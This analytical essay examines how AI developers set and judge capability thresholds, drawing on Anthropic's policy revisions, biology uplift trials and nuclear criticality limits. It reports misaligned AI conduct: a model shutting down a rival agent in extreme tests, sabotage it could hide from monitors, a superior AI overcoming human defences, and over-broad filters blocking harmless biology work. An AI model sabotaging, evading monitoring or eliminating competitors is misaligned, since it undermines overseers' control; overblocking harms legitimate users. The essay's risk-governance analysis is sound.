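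Defenders also don't all improve at the same rate. According to techUK, the NCSC warns that poorly protected organisations are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI. O'Keefe argued in a second essay from May 2024 that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. Uneven adoption among defenders is one way this could happen. If nine in ten hospitals adopt the new tools and attackers do too, the average hospital is safer, but the hospitals without the tools are in more danger than before. Whether T for a catastrophe rises or falls then depends on whether the catastrophe requires attacking most hospitals or only the weakest.

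Biology may not follow the same pattern. Software has a finite number of flaws, and a company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but nobody can do this for the human immune system.

### Danger measured against a baseline

In the water example, T for the state agency is negative because the agency could carry out the attack without AI. If T had to be low enough to cover every possible actor, every model, however weak, would be above it. Developers can deal with this by leaving such actors out or by assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

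Narayanan and Kapoor and CSIS all recommend assessing marginal risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, sets its cyber threshold where a model gives attackers enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Amazon similarly refers to help beyond what other public tools provide.

The idea is sensible when a single developer is deciding about a single model, because withholding a model prevents very little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. Uren (June 2026) applied this reasoning to Anthropic's Mythos in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that freely available models had made the dispute about it irrelevant.

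Alaga and Chen (2025) object that when developers compare each new model with whatever is already available, a rising baseline can make growing danger look acceptable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk. After ten releases that each add the full 0.2 points, the chance is 3 percent, even though every release met the rule. All the developers could have acted in good faith, since each compared its model with the risk at the time, which included the risk from models already released.

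Fixing the baseline at a date solves this problem, but if every model is compared with the original 1 percent, the first release uses up the whole allowance. All later developers would then have to withhold their models, even those that add nothing to what people can already download. That may be the right rule for a government trying to limit the total, but an individual developer can learn little from it about the effect of its own decision.

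Judgements of marginal risk also go out of date. In early 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and many colleagues found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The Firefox result came from a downloadable model, which makes it hard to make the same judgement about vulnerability detection in late 2026.

### Would a superior system win in any world?

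Some people who worry about AI takeover think the threshold can move only so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently superior AI to defeat humanity whatever defences people have prepared. Chess illustrates the reasoning, since an average club player who starts with an extra knight will still lose to the best program. The extra knight raises the skill the program needs to win, but only by a limited amount.

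Applied to T, the view is that there are two fixed levels with the real threshold always somewhere between them:

$$T_{\text{low}} \le T(a, d, t) \le T_{\text{high}}$$

A system below the lower level is harmless in every realistic world, and one above the upper level is dangerous in every realistic world. Defences matter only for systems in between. In the water example, the gang's threshold moved between 55 and 70 over the three months, so a model with a capability of 50 would have been too weak for the gang in every month, while one with 75 would always have been enough.

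The Zero Energy results give this view some support. The network's protections stopped every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none by GPT-6 Astra. If a well-designed network can stop one generation of models but not the next, the band is narrow relative to how fast models improve, and a developer relying on such defences would gain months at most. But no one was defending the network, and the band would be wider if an alert security team could have stopped Astra too.

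It would also be wider for harms that require materials. A chess program needs only its moves, while a system trying to get a nuclear weapon needs uranium. Yudkowsky answers that a superior mind would find another route, and Sotala's crucial capabilities suggest that it would need to be strong in only a few areas to do so. These arguments make it less likely that any one missing resource would stop such a system, but they don't establish where the upper level is.

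The view is weakest where defenders have AI of their own. In the chess example, the handicapped program plays a human. If the club player could consult an equally good program, an extra knight would usually be enough to win, however strong the two programs were. Similarly, if defenders can rely on their AIs, "sufficiently superior" has to mean superior to those AIs. There might then be no fixed upper level, because the capability needed to win would rise as those AIs improved. Yudkowsky doubts that people could trust the AIs on their own side. If he is right, the upper level exists and depends on human abilities.

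## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

Even if the world's defences stayed as they are, so that T stopped moving, a developer would have to decide whether its newest model was above or below T. Companies have found this harder than they expected. In February 2026, after two and a half years of working with preset capability levels, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

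A case can be doubtful because the developer doesn't know enough about the model, for example whether it would help a novice grow a virus, or because the threshold refers to "significant" help and the help is middling. People who disagree about a case can ask whether they would still disagree if they knew every fact about the model and its users. They lack a clear definition if they would, and a measurement if they wouldn't.

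### Heaps and hidden lines

Philosophers call words such as "heap" and "significant" vague because they have borderline cases. The sorites paradox shows why this is a problem. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. But anyone who accepts both statements can remove grains one at a time and conclude that a single grain is a heap. The same reasoning applies to a threshold defined as "significant" help. If a model that makes a novice a thousand times as likely to build a weapon gives significant help, then so does a model that gives a very slightly smaller increase, and so on down to a model that makes no difference.

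Epistemicists reject the natural conclusion that "heap" has no exact lower limit. Timothy Williamson argued in his 1994 book *Vagueness* that there is an exact limit and that nobody can know where it is. He thinks the limit depends on how people use the word, in such a complicated way that slightly different habits of speech would have put it elsewhere, so anyone who guessed the right number would be right by luck. Critics find it hard to believe that ordinary speech could determine one number. Williamson replies that denying the limit is worse, because it means giving up the principle that every statement is either true or false.

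No test will find the edge of "significant help", whether the edge doesn't exist or can't be known, so a developer has to choose one. For instance, it could define help as significant if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success.

Williamson's account is also useful when the threshold is sharp. He holds that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who can judge the size of a crowd to within 100 people can know that a crowd of 20,000 is bigger than 15,000, but not that it is bigger than 19,950. Similarly, testers whose scores may be off by up to ten points can know that a model is below a limit only if it is more than ten points below.

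Vague terms work well enough in clear cases. GPT-2 was clearly of little use to a bioterrorist, even without a definition of "significant help." Judging whether a model had crossed the threshold became difficult when models got close to it.

### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chatbots. The policy was a set of if-then commitments built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required strict safeguards for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time it needed them. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act as well.

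The thresholds began to change within about a year. One of them covered an AI able to copy itself and survive on its own. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, explains that in October 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests. Anthropic had chosen it partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought that reaching it called for ASL-3. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead had assessors argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

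Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company says it takes a precautionary approach, putting safeguards in place when models have clearly approached a threshold but it can't tell whether they have passed it.

Precautionary safeguards can block harmless work, and they can also fail. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes an October 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the biology filters block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier.

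By February 2026 Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. This uncertainty undermined the plan to persuade others, because a company can add safeguards on a suspicion, while a government will probably want better evidence before it restricts a whole industry.

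The threshold for automated AI research was just as hard to judge. At the time, a model would cross it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that less would depend on this judgment.

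### A policy that relies less on lines

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions specified stricter safeguards for higher capability levels and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 keeps the existing ASL-3 protections. For higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, though Anthropic doesn't commit to following all of the policy's recommendations alone. The company commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk.

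A company that assesses risk directly can say something useful about a model without first deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. But the terms "strong argument" and "significantly more likely" are also vague. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good assessment is, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

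*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses the change and presents their views, not GovAI's. They describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A vague threshold makes this incentive more harmful, because a company that wants to stay below it only has to prefer the convenient reading, without hiding a fact as it would have to with a sharp, measurable threshold.

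They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the implied promise to pause, which makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely, because they value the extra transparency and think honesty about constraints is better than promises the company won't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment".

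### What the biology trials measured

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe and to deploy them. AI has helped novices much more with written plans than with laboratory work, so whether models are near this threshold depends partly on which kind of help counts.

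*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

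Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with the internet group. Because this is a ratio of odds, they were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, for example, 54 percent of the AI group would have done so, which is 2.7 times the share.

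*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices did similarly well on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI beat experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had results for both groups.

| Study | What it measured | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible plan | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |
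| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, no significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | Succeeding at a typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |

The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty in each estimate.

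Anthropic's threshold concerns a weapon that someone has made and deployed, so the laboratory result is more relevant to it than the written plan. But participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, and the threshold also covers groups. A group that included someone with laboratory experience might mainly need the plan. None of these studies tested whether AI helps people obtain materials or deploy a weapon.

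The laboratory trial is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the researchers estimate the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though they were no more likely to finish.

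*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that a trial can't detect help from AI if most people succeed without it. Cell culture came closer to this problem, since 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, compared with 69 percent of the AI group.

The evidence on whether heavier use helps is also mixed. People in the laboratory trial who used AI more did no better at cell culture, but the UK AI Security Institute reports from its internal studies that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

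A larger trial would narrow the range of 0.74 to 2.62, and a newer one would cover stronger models. But even if a perfect trial found that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, someone would still have to decide whether that counts as "significantly" helping them. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what meaningful help for novices means.

### Rewriting the definitions

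A company can remove some of this doubt by writing better definitions, as Anthropic tried to do several times in 2026. Its threshold for AI research is the clearest example. By April, a model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from July, adds that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly.

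The addition can change whether the threshold counts as crossed. Suppose capabilities still rise by 10 points a year, as they used to, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help because the easy ideas have run out. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI. That meets the April wording if AI research is plausibly responsible, but the July wording requires a rate of 20. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives little reason to expect. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

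A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it could be making it harder to cross. Anthropic's July change did this to the research threshold, but its May change to the threshold for novel weapons had mixed effects. The earlier wording referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes comparable damage, which is a lower bar. But the AI must now be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, whereas before it only had to help significantly.

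The May revision also made the threshold more precise. According to its footnotes, the team using the AI might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and there are perhaps a few hundred relevant experts. The footnotes also define the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date avoids a problem that Alaga and Chen identified in assessments of marginal risk, where the baseline rises with each release.

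METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much a better definition can help. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic's models seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

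The threshold is 2 and the best estimate is about 2, so the measurement is not precise enough to show whether the threshold has been crossed. The policy's wording is also ambiguous. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but the policy doesn't specify how large a share counts as "substantially". Outsiders can't easily check either point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

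### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw their lines

Other companies' thresholds have similar gaps. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Weapons made by non-experts | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Progress at twice the earlier rate |
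| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | At the higher of two levels, a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at a severe scale | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

If AI doubled the pace of research at all three companies, Anthropic's models would reach its threshold and OpenAI's would be well short of its higher threshold. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether double is "substantially" faster. OpenAI's comparison is clearer because it uses a fixed date, but "meaningful" is no more exact than "significant". DeepMind's weapons threshold is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm.

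The companies' tests also differ from their thresholds. OpenAI's framework uses automated tests to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, then calls for closer investigation with experts. DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set so that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. A model can therefore clearly trigger an alert while it remains uncertain whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI had the same difficulty as Anthropic in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

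### Probably low, but not ruled out

Thresholds for misuse at least concern what people can do with a model, whereas Anthropic's threshold for misalignment also depends on what the model might do by itself. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. It applies only if these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

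ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. The change reflected behaviour in extreme test scenarios. For example, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival when several AI agents competed for resources.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

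These judgements are consistent. A doctor can believe that a patient is probably healthy and also that the patient's test would have missed the disease. But if limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, someone has to notice when capability is no longer limited. METR had made a similar criticism in May, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

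### Missing measurements and missing definitions

For each of Anthropic's four thresholds, some of the doubt comes from missing facts and some from the wording.

| Threshold | What nobody has measured well enough | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | How much current models help novices in a laboratory, and with obtaining materials | How much help is "significant" |
| Novel weapons | Whether a funded team with a model could do without a world-leading expert | How completely the model must replace the expert |
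| Automated research | Whether progress is more or less than twice as fast | Which tests represent "aggregate capabilities", and how much of the speed-up AI must cause |
| Misalignment | How well models can hide sabotage, and whether they are inclined to try | How much reliance, access and subterfuge is enough |

Making the missing measurements takes time and money, and they go out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A company can supply a missing definition simply by deciding on one, but if it does so after seeing the results, it can choose the definition that gives the answer it prefers.

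Medical researchers guard against this by registering what will count as success before a trial begins. Hong and colleagues did the same with their main outcome. They later lowered the standard for producing the virus, but before they knew which participants had used AI. Before its next trial, a developer could likewise publish how large an improvement in novices' success would count as significant help. The number would be partly arbitrary, like the voting age, but outsiders could check the result against it.

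## Can a safe limit be set without a single threshold?

Nuclear engineers have no single figure for critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, yet their limits have kept accidents rare. An AI developer might also be able to set effective limits without a single threshold T. It could look for a limit that holds even in the worst conditions, compare a new model with an older one it knows is safe, or limit the risk of harm instead of the capability.

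### Why there is no single critical mass

When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. But some neutrons escape, and surrounding materials absorb others. Engineers express the balance as the effective multiplication factor:

$$k = \frac{\text{neutrons produced}}{\text{neutrons absorbed} + \text{neutrons that escape}}$$

A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself at exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

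Clayton (2010), in *Anomalies of Nuclear Criticality, Revision 6*, explains that the amount of material needed to reach k = 1 depends on its shape, its container, what it is mixed with and what is nearby. For example, adding a little water to plutonium spreads it out, so more plutonium is needed to sustain a reaction. But water also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split plutonium atoms. At about 32 grams of plutonium per litre, a sphere surrounded by water needs only about 530 grams, roughly a tenth of what solid metal would need. Below about 7 grams per litre, no amount is enough. Reducing the material's density usually raises the critical mass, but the American Nuclear Society notes that it sometimes has the opposite effect.

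AI safety has no equivalent of k, a single number that accounts for shape, mixture and surroundings and whose threshold is always 1. Even when k is available, other measures of distance from the threshold are unreliable. In Clayton's calculations for uranium and water, a sphere with half the critical volume can have a k anywhere from about 0.75, which leaves a comfortable margin, to about 0.96, which leaves a thin one, depending on the concentration.

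### A limit for the worst case

Measuring everything that affects k would be impractical for many everyday jobs. Within stated conditions, engineers can instead limit one quantity so strictly that the others no longer matter. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the country's nuclear regulator, has published many of these single-parameter limits.

One single-parameter limit applies to uranyl fluoride, a uranium compound, dissolved in water. CNSC's *Guidance for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, from 2010, sets this limit at 0.76 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the reaction. Below that amount, the solution can be in a tank of any shape and at any concentration. If the operator also keeps uranium-235 to no more than 5 percent of the uranium, the limit rises to 1.64 kilograms. CNSC calls the single-parameter limits "inconveniently and uneconomically small" for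 many purposes, which is why operators control a second quantity.

Both limits apply only if the solution stays uniform and its surroundings raise k no more than an unlimited thickness of water would. Operators must also add their own margin. CNSC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2018), which replaced the earlier guide without changing its requirements, sets the minimum margin at 5 percent of k when engineers calculate k.

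Applied to AI, the worst-case limit is

$$T_{\text{worst}} = \min_{x \in X} T(x)$$

X is the set of conditions the developer must allow for, such as different users, tools and defences. T(x) is the capability needed to cause the harm in condition x. A system below T<sub>worst</sub> is safe in all these conditions, so the developer doesn't have to predict which will occur. If several skills matter, the limit becomes a region of the graph on the safe side of the threshold surface in every condition.

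The most dangerous condition can lie between the extremes. An engineer who tested only solid plutonium and very weak solutions would miss the dangerous mixture in between. Similarly, a state laboratory may not need an AI's help and a complete novice may be unable to use it, so a model might add the most danger when used by someone with intermediate skill. Testing the model with only one expert and one beginner could miss that danger.

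### What a worst-case limit would need for AI

A developer would first have to decide which conditions to include in X. This is easier for nuclear engineers working with water, because adding water beyond a certain thickness doesn't reflect any more neutrons, so a calculation that assumes unlimited water covers every real tank and flood. A few materials, such as beryllium and heavy water, can be worse than ordinary water, but a plant can keep them out. For many AI tasks, nobody has found a similar limit, and people keep inventing ways to get more out of the same model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can rule out almost no conditions.

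The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) requires the neutron multiplication factor, k, to stay below the limit in normal operation and in "credible abnormal conditions", meaning those likely to occur at least once in a million years. Engineers don't have to allow for rarer events, so even a worst-case limit depends on a judgement about probability. They can estimate how often a pipe leaks or an earthquake strikes, but no comparable record exists of how often someone discovers a much better way to use an AI model.

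Engineers also need a way to calculate the lowest critical mass. CNSC requires them to check their method, which is based on neutron physics, against experiments in which a chain reaction sustained itself or came close. Agreement with another calculation doesn't count, so engineers without experimental data can't meet the requirement. By that standard, agreement between two forecasts of AI danger wouldn't validate either one. Experimental data can be scarce even in nuclear engineering. Clayton notes that decades after the first chain reaction, there were still few data on uranium with between about 6 and 93 percent uranium-235.

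Some of these experiments can find the threshold without crossing it. Engineers put a source of neutrons next to the material and count how many neutrons come out as they add more. In the simplest case the material multiplies the source by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 - k}$$

so M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If they plot 1/M against the amount of material, the line falls towards zero, and the point where it would reach zero is the critical amount. Clayton warns that precise measurements are difficult because the count depends on where the source is. Still, the experimenters know what value to expect at the threshold. A developer can plot a model's score on a hacking test too, but nobody knows what score the model would have when a catastrophe became possible.

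A cautious limit can be set without a full theory. Thomas (1978) recounts in *Nuclear Safety Guide* that the first version of that American handbook, from 1956, was deliberately conservative, and that its writers settled most of their disagreements in favour of the stricter rule. Better calculations later replaced what the 1978 preface calls "undefined but adequate factors of safety". Engineers could know that a limit was safe without knowing by how much, because experiments had shown them where chain reactions began. They could also learn from accidents. Thomas lists seven at processing plants between 1958 and 1970. Such accidents can kill people nearby, but the industry could study them and carry on.

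### When the lowest threshold is already too low

Even if a developer could calculate T<sub>worst</sub>, existing models might already exceed it. In the earlier example of an attack on a region's water supply, a criminal gang needed a model with a capability of 65 in January, 55 in June and 70 in October. A single limit for the whole year would have to be 55, which would rule out a model with a capability of 60, even though that model was below the gang's threshold in January and October. If the state agency is included, the lowest threshold is −20, which every model exceeds.

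Leaving out actors who need no help solves only the second problem. To solve the first, the developer could control another factor, as the uranium operator does. If the developer checked its customers well enough to keep gangs out, the lowest remaining threshold would be the novice's 80, which is 20 points above a model at 60.

The value of the extra room depends on how reliable the control is. The share of uranium-235 in a batch is a reliable control because raising it takes a large industrial plant. A customer check is less reliable, since a criminal can get past it with a stolen identity. CNSC prefers controls that don't rely on people following rules. For example, it recommends using a vessel too narrow to hold a critical amount over telling workers not to overfill a wide one. The closest equivalent for an AI agent might be a computer with no network connection, rather than an instruction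 not to use the network.

CNSC also wants designs in which an accident would take at least two unlikely, independent changes happening at the same time. Combining customer checks with a filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't meet this standard, because someone who steals the model's weights gets past both. A second protection would count as independent only if it survived the theft, as a rule that DNA companies screen their orders would.

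### Comparing a new model with an older one

A developer can sometimes argue that a model is safe without locating any threshold. Suppose it has good evidence that model B can't cause a particular catastrophe, and it wants to release model A. If A is no stronger than B in any relevant respect, and people will use it in the same world with the same access, A can't cause the catastrophe either. In symbols, the condition is

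$$a_i \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the two models' levels of skill i.

This argument only requires the developer to rank A and B on each skill. The developer doesn't have to know how much weaker A is, how the skills combine, or whether the threshold surface is flat or stepped. If lowering a skill never makes a system more dangerous, A must be on the same side of the surface as B.

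That last condition can fail. An AI that is worse at recognising a false cover story is easier for a criminal to use, just as diluting plutonium can make it more dangerous. The developer should therefore compare the two models' restraint as well as the skills that help someone cause harm. It should also compare their price and speed, because a model that is no more capable than B but costs a tenth as much to run would let an attacker with a fixed budget run ten times as many copies.

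The method rarely covers a new frontier model, because companies build new models to be better than the old ones at something. Suppose ten skills matter, and the new model has an 80 percent chance of beating the old one on each, independently of the others. The chance that it beats the old one on none is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. Real skills tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance is higher, but a company would have little reason to release a model that improved on nothing unless it was cheaper. Comparing the new model with a rival's doesn't help much, because leading models from different companies usually have different strengths.

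The method is more useful for a cut-down version of a model that a company already offers, as long as the company has weakened every skill that matters. It doesn't apply if the company offers the old model through its own website but publishes the weights of the new one, since users then have different access. It may also stop applying over time, because evidence that B was harmless in 2024 is of little use for judging A in 2026 if criminals have better tools by then.

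A developer might relax the rule and allow A to be slightly stronger than B. But if each of 20 successive models is 5 percent stronger than the one before, the last is about 2.5 times as strong as the first. Anthropic's 2025 policies avoided this by measuring improvements from the last fully assessed model, not the last model released.

The older model must also have been shown to be safe, and already being on the market isn't enough to show that. Jackson and colleagues found that most companies' cyber thresholds compare new models with existing AI systems, which measures only the marginal risk. If the existing systems are dangerous, a new model that adds no risk beyond theirs is still dangerous.

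### Limits on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a risk threshold instead, which limits the harm itself. It might cap the probability of an event killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having such limits. The main one is that the public cares about risk, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. Risk can also be compared across fields. A hacking score and a biology score have no common unit, but expected deaths mean the same in both fields, so a company can avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And because the limit doesn't require any particular safeguard, companies can adopt better ones as they appear.

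The risk limits that society accepts outside AI vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that a chance of one in a million a year is acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while one in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Buhl and colleagues' outline safety case for AI used one in ten million, which is a tenth of the level accepted under the British limit and 100 times the level ruled out under the Swiss one.

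A company can use a risk threshold to work out a capability threshold. Suppose N people a year attempt an attack with a model's help, and each has a small chance p(C) of success, which rises with the model's capability C. The capability threshold T is then the level at which

$$N \times p(T) = r$$

where r is the acceptable number of successful attacks a year. If r is one in 1,000 and ten people a year try, the model can give each of them at most a one in 10,000 chance. If 1,000 people try, the most it can give them is one in a million. Suppose that every ten points of capability make success ten times as likely. T is then 20 points lower in the second case, although nothing about the model or the attack is different.

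T is then the point at which the estimated risk reaches a level that someone has chosen, so danger doesn't have to begin suddenly there. But the company has to estimate N, and Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is split, since companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

They acknowledge that risk is hard to estimate because few incidents exist to learn from, people understand poorly why AI systems fail, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any field. Experience alone is almost useless for harms this rare. After n years without an event, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Confirming that the rate is below one in ten million per year would take about 30 million years without an event.

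Companies also have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing the problem among assessors so that none of them controls the total. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with getting the materials, and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon. Koessler and colleagues still recommend that for now risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because of all these difficulties.

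### Phishing as a network of probabilities

In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues proposed making estimates of cyber risk more systematic by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that affect a risk, with probabilities attached. They objected that companies treat a model as safe until it crosses a capability threshold and dangerous afterwards.

Each node in the diagram is a variable with several possible states. The quality of an AI-written email, for example, might be poor, good or expert. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, and a table gives the probability of each state for each combination of causes. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

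Hard data is scarce, so expert opinion has to fill many of the gaps. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each opinion the weight of a certain number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 30 percent of attacks of some kind succeed, and that view gets the weight of ten attacks. If 20 of the next 40 real attacks succeed, the new estimate is

$$\frac{3 + 20}{10 + 40} = 46\%$$

The expert's opinion counts for less as real cases accumulate.

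Their worked example is phishing, and they gathered evidence on both attack and defense. In one study, 54 percent of recipients clicked on fully automated AI messages, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. Their example network links the AI's language skill and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. They don't calculate a final risk because the network is an illustration, and they acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting test results into probabilities.

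A simplified version shows what such a network can do. Let *a* be the share of phishing messages that use AI and *f* the share of companies with an AI filter. Assume that the AI filter lets 3 percent of phishing messages through and an ordinary filter lets half through. The chance that a message reaches someone who clicks on it is then

$$P = [0.54a + 0.12(1 - a)] \times [0.03f + 0.5(1 - f)]$$

| Situation | Messages using AI | Companies with an AI filter | Chance of a click |
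|---|---|---|---|
| Few on either side use AI | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Attackers adopt it first | 80% | 20% | 19% |
| Defenders catch up | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| The same, but attackers pick only companies with ordinary filters | 80% | 80% | 23% |

The first three rows show the advantage over a fixed capability threshold, because the estimate rises and falls with the defences while the AI stays the same. The last two rows use the same evidence about AI and filters. The only difference is that the fourth adds an arrow from a company's filter to the attackers' choice of target, which makes a click four times as likely. With a limit of 10 percent, the third situation would pass and the fourth would fail.

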